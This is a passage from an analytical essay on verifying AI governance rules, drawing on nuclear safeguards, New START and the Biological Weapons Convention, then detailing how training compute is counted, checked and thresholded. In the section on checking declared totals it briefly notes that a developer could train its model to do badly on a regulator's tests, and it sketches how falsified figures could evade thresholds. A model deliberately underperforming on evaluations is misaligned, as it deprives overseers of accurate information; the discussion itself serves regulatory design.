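Before nuclear material arrives at a new plant, the country must send the IAEA design information, including the plant's location, capacity and layout, how material will flow through the plant, and where staff will measure it. The IAEA uses this information to divide the plant into material balance areas, for which staff can measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves. The country also lists all the nuclear material it has when its agreement with the IAEA begins.

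From then on, the country reports every change in each area within 30 days of the end of the month it happened in. Each report identifies the batch, where it came from and where it went. A reporting form from the IAEA (2017) has coded fields for the type of change, the measurement point and the receiver, which makes it easier to match one plant's shipment with another's receipt. Staff also periodically measure what is physically present, and the country reports the results batch by batch.

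The IAEA can then calculate a material balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150. Its books should show 550 kilograms. If staff measure only 547, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be imprecise. The IAEA therefore has to state both the amount unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

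The IAEA judges the gap between a plant's recorded and measured nuclear material against the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which someone might make a nuclear explosive. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. At a small plant, good accounts can reveal a loss of that size. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of just 1% is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Small thefts could add up to a significant quantity and still fall within that error, which is one reason the IAEA also uses seals and cameras.

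Inspectors check the figures that go into the balance by comparing the country's reports with the plant's records, which the plant must keep for at least five years. They can also measure the material themselves, check the calibration of instruments, and obtain duplicates of the plant's samples. If one step in a process is commercially sensitive, the country can ask the IAEA to draw a special balance area around it. Inspectors then measure what goes in and what comes out without learning what happens in between. The same approach may also help rival states check each other's data centers.

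These checks work only for material that has been declared. Under the 1972 template, inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed "strategic points" and look at the records. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed the country's agreement or a decision by the IAEA's Board. Iraq exploited these limits by carrying out some of its secret work, discovered in 1991, at Tuwaitha, the same research center where inspectors had been regularly checking its declared nuclear fuel.

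After Iraq, the IAEA concluded that its existing agreements allowed some improvements but that others needed new legal authority. The Additional Protocol of 1997, a separate and voluntary agreement, provided that authority. Countries that join must declare many things that need not involve nuclear material, such as research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the manufacture and export of centrifuge parts, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

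Most of these extra declarations are descriptions, so the IAEA cannot check them by seeing whether quantities balance. It looks for contradictions instead. A country that buys centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment work, for example, would have to explain the purchase. Precise quantities help to show that a declaration is correct, but showing that it is complete seems to depend more on covering many loosely related things, because someone hiding a program then has to keep all of them consistent.

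### Missiles: a list with serial numbers

New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The two governments kept a shared database of these weapons, including their types and locations. They notified each other of changes and exchanged complete data twice a year.

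Each missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fueled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, and again when the missile arrived at its destination, so the United States knew where and when to point its satellites. Each side could also carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year, during which inspectors could count the warheads on a missile and check the number against the declaration. They could also visit sites that the other side said it had closed. Both governments promised not to hide weapons from satellites in ways that would impede verification, though they could keep using covers and shelters at missile bases.

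The treaty sometimes gave up accuracy to make counting easier. It counted the actual warheads on missiles, but each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers, far more than this rule would suggest. Both governments knew this and preferred a number that they could easily check. (H100-equivalents involve a similar compromise.)

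Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia then suspended its participation in early 2023 and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. American intelligence could still tell that Russia had not gone far beyond the limits. But for 2024 the State Department could say only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number. This suggests that the declarations had helped the United States check for small violations, which satellites and other intelligence could not rule out on their own.

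New START expired on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had not responded to Russia's offer to keep to the limits informally for another year. Russia says it will still respect the limits as long as the United States does. Neither side now sends the other the data needed to check this promise.

### Biological weapons: reports without inspections

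The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no procedure for checking that members comply. Since 1987, members have instead exchanged yearly reports called confidence-building measures, which no inspector follows up on. The subjects covered include high-security laboratories, biodefense programs, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programs.

For most of that time, fewer than half of the members sent a report each year, and recently only about half have. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, add that there are doubts about how complete and accurate the reports are, that few people analyze them, and that many are not openly available. *CBM statistics* (2024), a web page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), shows which countries have reported but links only to the reports they have agreed to make public. The Soviet Union took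 part in these exchanges even though it had a huge secret biological weapons program when they began.

States have failed to agree on a verification system for biological weapons partly because of the technology. An article in War on the Rocks draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with fermenters. A silo is large, fixed and comparatively easy to recognize, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a weapon, perhaps in a building full of unrelated trade secrets. Tracking quantities doesn't help much either, because anyone with a small sample of a bacterium can grow more. The article also attributes the failure to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial secrets, biodefense and export controls.

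More than fifty years after countries signed the treaty, members still disagree about how to approach verification. CBW Events reported in August 2025 that some countries saw voluntary transparency exercises as a way to test ideas for verification, while others saw them as a distraction from it. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, a working group has a mandate to develop measures on compliance and verification, possibly including legally binding ones.

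### What a false report would contradict

The treaties differ in how much states must declare and, perhaps more importantly, in whether a verifier has anything to compare the declaration with.

| Regime | What countries declare | What a verifier can compare it with | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, Schedule 2 | Exact amounts by site | Plant records, samples, trading partners' figures | Undeclared plants |
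| Chemical, Schedule 3 | Production in ranges | A short visit and samples | Growth within a range |
| Nuclear, INFCIRC/153 | Measured batches and every change | Inspectors' own measurements, other plants' receipts | Material never entered in the books |
| Nuclear, Additional Protocol | Buildings, research, equipment and exports | Swabs, satellite images, trade reports | Hidden work that leaves no trace |
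| New START | Individual weapons and their locations | Satellites and warhead counts | Weapons outside the treaty, such as short-range ones |
| Biological | Laboratories, outbreaks, past programs | Nothing that the treaty provides | Whatever a country leaves out |

To lie about its plutonium, a country would have to falsify plant records, fool the inspectors' instruments and perhaps persuade another country to misreport a shipment, whereas it could leave a laboratory out of its biological report without falsifying anything else. Requiring more precise numbers in that report wouldn't change this. Numbers help when they must match a figure that the declaring country doesn't control, and categories are usually too broad for such a figure to contradict.

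States report their nuclear accounts monthly, and New START notifications arrived within days, so each new entry had to be consistent with earlier ones. A series of declarations gives a verifier much more to work with than a single declaration, however detailed.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Chips are easy enough to count that a list of them could work much as New START's list of missiles did. It is harder to declare what the chips are doing in a way that others can verify.

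Taking 8 kilograms of plutonium from a plant reduces its stock by 8 kilograms, but a company that uses its chips for a month on a forbidden training run still has all of them afterwards. An inspector who counts the chips will find nothing wrong. Compute accounting therefore has to cover the chips' time, and idle time leaves no stock to measure.

The same chips can also do both permitted and forbidden work, so in this respect a data center is more like a fermenter than a missile silo. The article in War on the Rocks notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might want to see how the chips are connected, how busy they are, and even the training work itself. That would reveal much more than a warhead count did, which makes the trade-off between transparency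 and security harder.

AI also has no stable equivalent of the significant quantity. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, so the IAEA has used the same figure of 8 kilograms for decades. The compute needed to train a dangerous model falls as training methods improve. *Verification for International AI Governance* conservatively assumes that this may happen quickly and that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, a treaty would need to keep lowering its compute thresholds and inspect smaller and smaller sites.

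The report nevertheless judges that states could verify rules about data center computing after about five years of serious effort, though they could not do so today. This is partly because cryptography can help prove what a computer did, while nothing comparable exists for a plutonium plant. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, makes a more cautious case for cooperation. It draws on past cooperation between the US and China and discusses how to turn broad AI goals into claims that someone can check, but stresses that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

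Finished models are probably the least suited to any kind of accounting. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Anyone with access can copy it without reducing the existing stock, so there is no material balance to calculate. Models are in this respect more like bacteria than like missiles or chips, and a regime that relied on declarations of how many copies exist would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention.

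## How is training compute counted, and how can the figure be checked?

Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. A developer can calculate the amount of arithmetic involved either from the chips or from the model itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both figures so that a regulator can compare them.

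### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Peak speed is the chips' rated maximum, and utilization is the share of it that they achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish, so utilization in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

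Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta published an unusual amount about it. Meta's model card, which appears on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, gives 30.84 million hours of H100 time for the 405B model. Meta also says that it used more than 16,000 H100s, which would have needed about 78 days if they all ran throughout. The training used a 16-bit number format, according to Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, and an H100's rated speed in that format is 989 trillion operations per second. Meta put utilization in the main phase at about 40%. This gives:

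30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Two of these inputs, the number format and the utilization, are easy to get wrong. Assuming the faster 8-bit format would give 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the same chip-hours. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the utilization could only place the total between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Counting from the model

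The other method needs no information about the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token, which is a word or part of a word. A dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. If the developer of a mixture-of-experts model reported only the model's total parameters, a verifier could overestimate the compute several times over.

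The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per token for each active parameter, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction by multiplying each active parameter by one number and adding the product to a sum. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to correct the model's errors. For each parameter, it calculates how the error depends on the parameter and how the error depends on the signal that reached the parameter. The second result is needed to correct earlier layers. Each of these calculations takes another multiplication and addition. If a developer freezes some parameters, the software skips the first calculation for them, so they take four operations instead of six.

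*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. The formula leaves out most of the computation for "attention", in which the model compares each token with others in the same text. This computation grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues included such details and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more. The difference is small because only about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens, while most of it used texts of about 8,000.

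The hardware estimate is about 16% above the simple one. The chips probably didn't run at 40% for every one of those 30.84 million hours, since some of the time would have gone on restarts and other interruptions. A gap of this size is nothing unusual. Across 23 models for which developers had published enough information, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest using the geometric mean of the two estimates, which for Llama 3.1 405B is about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. (An annex to their study says harmonic mean instead, but with estimates this close it makes almost no difference.)

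The factor of 6 could also change as training methods do. The study suggests that it might fall as low as 0.16 for some networks with one-bit weights, but that figure comes from energy savings, and an addition that uses very little energy is still an operation. If a regulator accepted 0.16, developers could cut their declared totals almost 40-fold without reducing their arithmetic by nearly as much.

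### What belongs in the total

Neither formula specifies which work to count. The EU threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, which under the AI Act covers activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training, the long main stage in which a language model learns to predict text, counts under any definition, but there is much less agreement about other work.

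Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The European Commission (2025) starts from the broader rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* goes further and would count nearly all the compute a developer used on the project, including for unsuccessful work.

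All of these rules include **reinforcement learning**, but the simple formula can miss most of its compute, because it leaves out what the model uses to produce the attempts it learns from. AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to produce each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would have left out more than 99% of the compute. The proportions are less extreme in language models. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's developer used about 20% of its compute after pre-training, and they put the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B at around 1%.

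**Synthetic data.** Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. If that text isn't publicly accessible, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all of it, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten has to count all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that other models could also learn from. They point out that an auditor often can't tell which parts of a dataset were machine-written, or which model wrote them. These difficulties are real, but the Commission's rule seems closer to the law because the AI Act explicitly names synthetic data generation.

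In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* criticizes this kind of exemption. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but that figure left out the training of R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned. If the law exempts teachers, developers have a reason to put more of their compute into them. But one teacher may have many students, and adding all of its training compute to each student's total would count the same compute several times.

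**Merged models.** A developer can also build a new model by combining existing ones. Suppose it combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The European Commission would add up the compute behind all of the combined weights, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because combining the models may add few new abilities. They admit that developers could use their rule to hide compute, though they know of no evidence that anyone does.

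**Abandoned runs.** The Commission leaves out experiments that improved the model only through what people learned from them. It is less clear whether all five versions count if a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the best. This resembles generating 100 samples and keeping ten, where the Commission counts all 100. *Practical Principles* would count all five versions, and it criticizes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for guidelines that exclude the discarded ones.

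**Modified models.** A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model may not know how much compute the original took. Under a draft of the Commission's guidelines, as summarized by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, a company that modified a systemic-risk model took on a developer's duties if its changes used about a third of the compute, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the final guidelines, the modifier's technical documentation only has to cover the modification, so a regulator may need files from both companies to work out the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would leave out the compute used to train free, open models released by other developers, partly because nobody can reliably trace it. It suggests still counting the compute for models that the same developer released within about the previous six months, so that a developer can't publish a half-trained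 model, download it again and start counting from zero.

The rules also differ on whether to count compute used for safety work. *Practical Principles* would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that companies have no reason to skimp on it. Erben and colleagues advise against this exemption because safety training often makes a model more capable too. The Commission exempts testing, including red-teaming, that does not improve the model's capabilities.

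To see how much these choices matter, suppose Acme trained a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens were synthetic, the best tenth of 10 trillion generated by a larger Acme model with 400 billion active parameters. Acme trained the larger model on 25 trillion tokens and never released it or the text it generated. During reinforcement learning, the new model generated 5 trillion tokens and was trained on all of them. Acme also abandoned two earlier versions, which had used a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

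| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Final model's updates | EU guidelines | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | (2 + 6) × 200 billion × 5 trillion | 0.8 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Writing synthetic data | 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion | 0.8 × 10^25 | Left out | Counted | Counted |
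| Training the larger model | 6 × 400 billion × 25 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Abandoned versions | Known from Acme's records | 2.0 × 10^25 | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| **Total** | | | **3.2 × 10^25** | **4.0 × 10^25** | **12.0 × 10^25** |

(Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which is why the factor is 2 for synthetic data and 2 + 6 for reinforcement learning.)

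Acme could truthfully declare 3.2 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26 for the same model, or 2.4 × 10^25 if it counted only pre-training. The largest figure is five times the smallest. That gap is far bigger than both the usual difference between the two methods and the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes an itemized report that an auditor can check, in which the developer justifies each estimate and each exemption. This seems like the right solution, because a verifier with every item can recalculate the total under whichever definition it prefers, so it would matter less that California, New York and the EU define the total differently. Erben and colleagues would ask for somewhat less detail, letting developers skip detailed tracking of any techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the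 regulator asks about them.

### Checking a declared total

The easiest check is to compare the two estimates. They usually agree within a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. If the gap is between twofold and tenfold, a regulator could ask for the inputs and look for the cause. A developer could therefore report one figure several times too low without the gap alone being treated as evidence of a violation.

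The estimates are also less independent than they look. Developers often calculate utilization from the number of tokens their chips process per second and the number of operations each token should take. If a regulator then multiplies this utilization by peak speed, number of chips and time, the peak speed and number of chips cancel out, leaving tokens times operations per token, which is the parameter method again. Comparing the estimates is a real test only if the chip-hours and utilization come from separate records, such as job logs and activity counters on the chips.

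Energy use can provide a separate estimate of chip-hours. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million chip-hours would have used at most about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. If Meta's electricity meters had shown 60 gigawatt-hours for the same cluster over the same period, a regulator would have had good reason to ask what used the rest.

But the energy figure has to come from a meter to be a check on the declared hours. The 700 watts on Meta's model card is the chip's maximum rating, so multiplying it by those hours only restates them in a different unit. The card also gives emissions of 8,930 tons of carbon dioxide for the 405B model, based on the local power grid, and a verifier could roughly work out the energy from that. The card's "market-based" emissions can't be used this way, because they reflect the company's purchases of clean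 power and are reported as zero.

Electricity meters also can't show what the chips were computing, though the pattern of power use might give some indication. In a passage of Meta's paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta's engineers describe tens of thousands of chips pausing or restarting together, which made the data center's power use jump by tens of megawatts. Thousands of separate customer requests probably wouldn't cause such jumps, but a developer could try to smooth them out to hide a training run.

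Cloud providers have better records. For billing, they track which chips a customer rented, how the chips were connected and how long the customer used them. A regulator could use these records to calculate the most compute the customer could have used for training. Erben and colleagues note that the records could also reveal undeclared runs. However, a developer could split its work among several providers. The records are also less useful if the developer and the provider belong to the same company or work closely together. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would often need another government's help or the provider's goodwill.

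A regulator can also check whether a model performs unusually well for its declared compute. Larger training runs produce better models in a fairly predictable way, so a model that does much better than others with similar declared compute may have used more than its developer reported. This check doesn't require the developer to reveal secrets, but an honest developer may have found a better training method. In one experiment described in the study, extra training raised a small model's score on school math problems from 45% to 68% while adding only about 2% to its training compute. Unusually good performance is therefore a reason to ask questions but weak evidence of a false report. A dishonest developer could also avoid suspicion by training its model to do badly on the regulator's tests.

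A developer that lies consistently is the hardest case for all of these checks. Suppose Acme has another model with 200 billion active parameters, and pre-training on 20 trillion tokens took almost all of its 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilization, this would require about 17 million H100-hours. To get below the EU's threshold, Acme could declare 8 trillion tokens and 6.7 million H100-hours, and reduce its energy estimate in the same proportion. Both methods would then give 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, because Acme chose the false figures to match.

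To catch this lie, a verifier would need something Acme doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's invoice, a power company's meter readings or an employee willing to talk. (Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers.) The verifier could also re-run parts of the training, but only with access to Acme's code and data. Compute accounting might reveal the missing chip-hours, but if Acme's 300,000 chips were all H100s, the 10 million hidden hours would be only about 0.4% of what they could provide in a year. Unless Acme's accounts were extremely precise, the verifier couldn't distinguish the missing hours from ordinary idle time.

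### What a developer has to hand over

Others can recompute the total only if the declaration includes the inputs. Erben and colleagues consider hardware information less sensitive than information about a model's design and training data. They expect the same of utilization, although some companies may keep it confidential. The table applies this ranking to the inputs for the calculations above.

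| Input | Why it is needed | Commercial sensitivity | Record that could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips in each phase | Hardware method | Fairly low | Purchase records or cloud invoices |
| Hours of use in each phase | Hardware method | Fairly low | Job logs, electricity meters |
| Number format | Sets the peak speed | Fairly low | Training settings |
| Utilization | Hardware method | Moderate | Activity counters on the chips |
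| Active parameters | Parameter method | High | Model files |
| Training tokens and text lengths | Parameter method | High | Dataset records |
| Tokens generated, including discarded ones | Reinforcement learning and synthetic data | Probably high | Generation logs |
| Models merged, modified or used as teachers | Shows whose compute to include | Probably high | Saved versions of the models |
| Work left out, with reasons | Allows recalculation under another definition | Depends on the detail | Itemized report |

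The supporting records could get very large. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip. Averages are enough to recalculate a total, but they make it easier to hide a few million chip-hours. A reasonable compromise might be for developers to submit averages and keep the detailed logs, so that a verifier can request the logs for any week it chooses.

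Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as a regulator's main measure. It is simple, works for any training technique, and reveals less about how the developer builds its models. Its main weakness is that it can't separate two jobs that ran on the same chips at once, such as training and generating synthetic data. If a regulator's definition of training compute includes only one of those jobs, it will still need to ask for parameter and token counts. Meta published these figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it was also giving away. A company that sells access to a secret model has more to lose from disclosing them, and will presumably want to know who else would see them.

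## Where should the reporting threshold be set?

Most of the laws described so far use a developer's compute total mainly to decide which duties apply, so the threshold largely determines who has to declare anything. The EU set its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP, California and New York chose 10^26, and proposals for international treaties range from 10^22 to 10^27. Some of this spread comes from different aims, and the rest probably comes from disagreement about how quickly better training methods will make any fixed number out of date.

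### The case for training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before paying for it, using the planned size of the model and its training data. Test scores aren't available until the model exists, so a regulator that wants to know about a run before it starts has few other measures to choose from.

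Using more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, counting only the final training run and assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. Thresholds at these levels therefore exempt most university groups and small companies. They are also fairly hard to evade, because with a given training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a worse model. A benchmark threshold would be easier to evade, since a developer could lower its model's score without making the model much less capable.

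The weak point of a compute threshold is the link between compute and danger. More compute makes a model better at predicting its data, better prediction usually makes it more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. None of these steps is reliable, and harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a threshold only as an "initial filter" to select models for closer examination, and would base the required safeguards on tests of those models. The EU already takes a similar approach to online platforms, requiring them to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, although having that many users is not itself harmful.

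*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion. This support is less independent than it seems, because Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers and the study for the EU by Erben and colleagues.

### What each level catches

Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models of mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The EU's 10^25 threshold covered leading models such as GPT-4. The 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order was aimed at the next generation and covered no officially reported model at the time. Lower thresholds cover far more models. Pistillo and colleagues note that only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but over 200 had by mid-2024.

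Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in four proposals for international agreements. The treaty by Scher and colleagues, described earlier, has the lowest. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP. *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would both require a license for runs above 10^25 and ban runs above 10^27.

| FLOP | Rule or proposal | What happens above it | What it catches |
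|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | Runs far smaller than those of leading developers |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Documentation | Most general-purpose models |
| 10^23 | US proposal (lapsed) | Reporting | Models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Ban | Leading models, and many behind them |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notification and risk assessment | The leading models of 2023 and anything larger |
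| 10^25 | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | License | As above |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban | As above |
| 10^26 | US proposal (lapsed), California, New York | Reporting and safety duties | Models larger than any known in mid-2024 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | Ban | Models at least ten times larger again |

Heim and Koessler suggest that stricter duties should come with higher thresholds, so that heavy burdens fall on few developers. Scher and colleagues do the opposite. Their ban starts at a tenth of the level at which the EU requires notification and a risk assessment, and it would have made DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, illegal. The difference makes sense because a regulator can still investigate a worrying model that falls below a reporting threshold, whereas a ban with too high a threshold may let somebody legally build exactly what the treaty was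 supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues therefore leave a wide margin, but nobody knows how wide it should be. Andrea Miotti co-wrote a 2023 proposal for a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, and then the 2025 proposal for a ban above 10^27 FLOP.

The lower American threshold for biology also had a gap. It applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so it would not have covered a general model trained on every known protein sequence if the training data also included enough other text.

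Any threshold also needs a rule for which compute to count. The Acme model in the last section used 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP under the EU's guidelines, but 1.2 × 10^26 if Acme counted the whole project, so whether it exceeds a threshold of 10^26 FLOP depends on the rule.

### The same capability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who for this reason calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". How much this matters depends on how fast efficiency improves, and estimates of that rate vary widely.

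Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Efficiency therefore improved 2.7-fold each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to about 6-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly the same range, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 6-fold.

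Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. It found reductions of between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of around tenfold a year, but it had few examples and calls the method "quite unreliable". *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of threefold to 60-fold from several studies.

Small differences in the yearly rate compound quickly. EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, three years ago. The table shows how much compute a developer would now need to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP then.

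| Yearly improvement | Basis | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2.7-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 5 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 5 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | Highest estimate in *The Closing Window* | 5 × 10^19 |

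The last row is hard to believe, because a single H100 could perform 5 × 10^19 operations in about a day and a half, and nobody is known to have trained a model like GPT-4 with so little compute. But even the central estimate implies that a developer could match one of the models the EU had in mind with a twentieth of the compute that triggers the EU's rules.

These averages may still mislead about small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but for models trained with about 10^16 FLOP the gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a similar period. At the scale of 2023, most of the gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use.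 A better balance between model size and training data explains most of the rest. If this is right, dangerous capabilities may reach small developers more slowly than the averages suggest, and progress can come in sudden jumps whose timing a regulator can't predict.

### Capability added after pre-training

A developer can also improve a model after pre-training, often with little compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, with one exception, at most about 14%. They knew that improvements after pre-training could help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute, so they proposed setting the threshold up to ten times lower as a safety buffer while still counting only pre-training.

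A year later, the EU study by Erben, Heim and their colleagues recommended the broader count described in the last section, which includes reinforcement learning. Developers had begun to sell models trained to reason at length, and the old rule was starting to miss too much compute. The researchers admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025, although GPT-5 was the better model overall. A threshold between the two would have caught only the weaker one. The EU's threshold very likely catches both, so the case is stronger evidence against using compute to rank models than against using it as a rough filter. Erben and colleagues had warned that thresholds would stop working if developers mostly made improvements to existing models that took little compute,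 but they saw no sign of this in their data. GPT-5 is at least weak evidence of such a shift, though Epoch AI expected later models to use more compute again.

Inference is a bigger gap. A model that reasons for longer, or writes many answers and picks the best, can perform better without any extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. Inference is also getting cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the price of a given score on graduate-level science questions by a factor of about three each year for models with published weights.

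Erben and colleagues leave inference out because they expect a model's users, not its developer, to apply these techniques. This is reasonable for a model that anyone can download, but much less convincing for a company like OpenAI, which runs its own models and can decide how long they reason.

### How far the filter argument goes

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of these objections. If a threshold only selects models for scrutiny, catching a harmless model wastes some effort, and the regulator can still identify a dangerous model below the threshold by other means. In their reply to Hooker, Erben and colleagues rely on the European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold, and argue that a few dangerous small models don't justify lowering it for everyone.

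I think this reply works only if the Commission finds out about the small models. It could learn of them from the technical documentation that developers must keep, from outside researchers or from an incident, but by then the models may have been in use for months.

The reply doesn't work for a treaty that bans training runs above a certain size, because the threshold is then the rule itself and no later test corrects it. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments must lower the threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model, controlling compute would probably no longer be feasible.

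### Lowering the threshold or raising it

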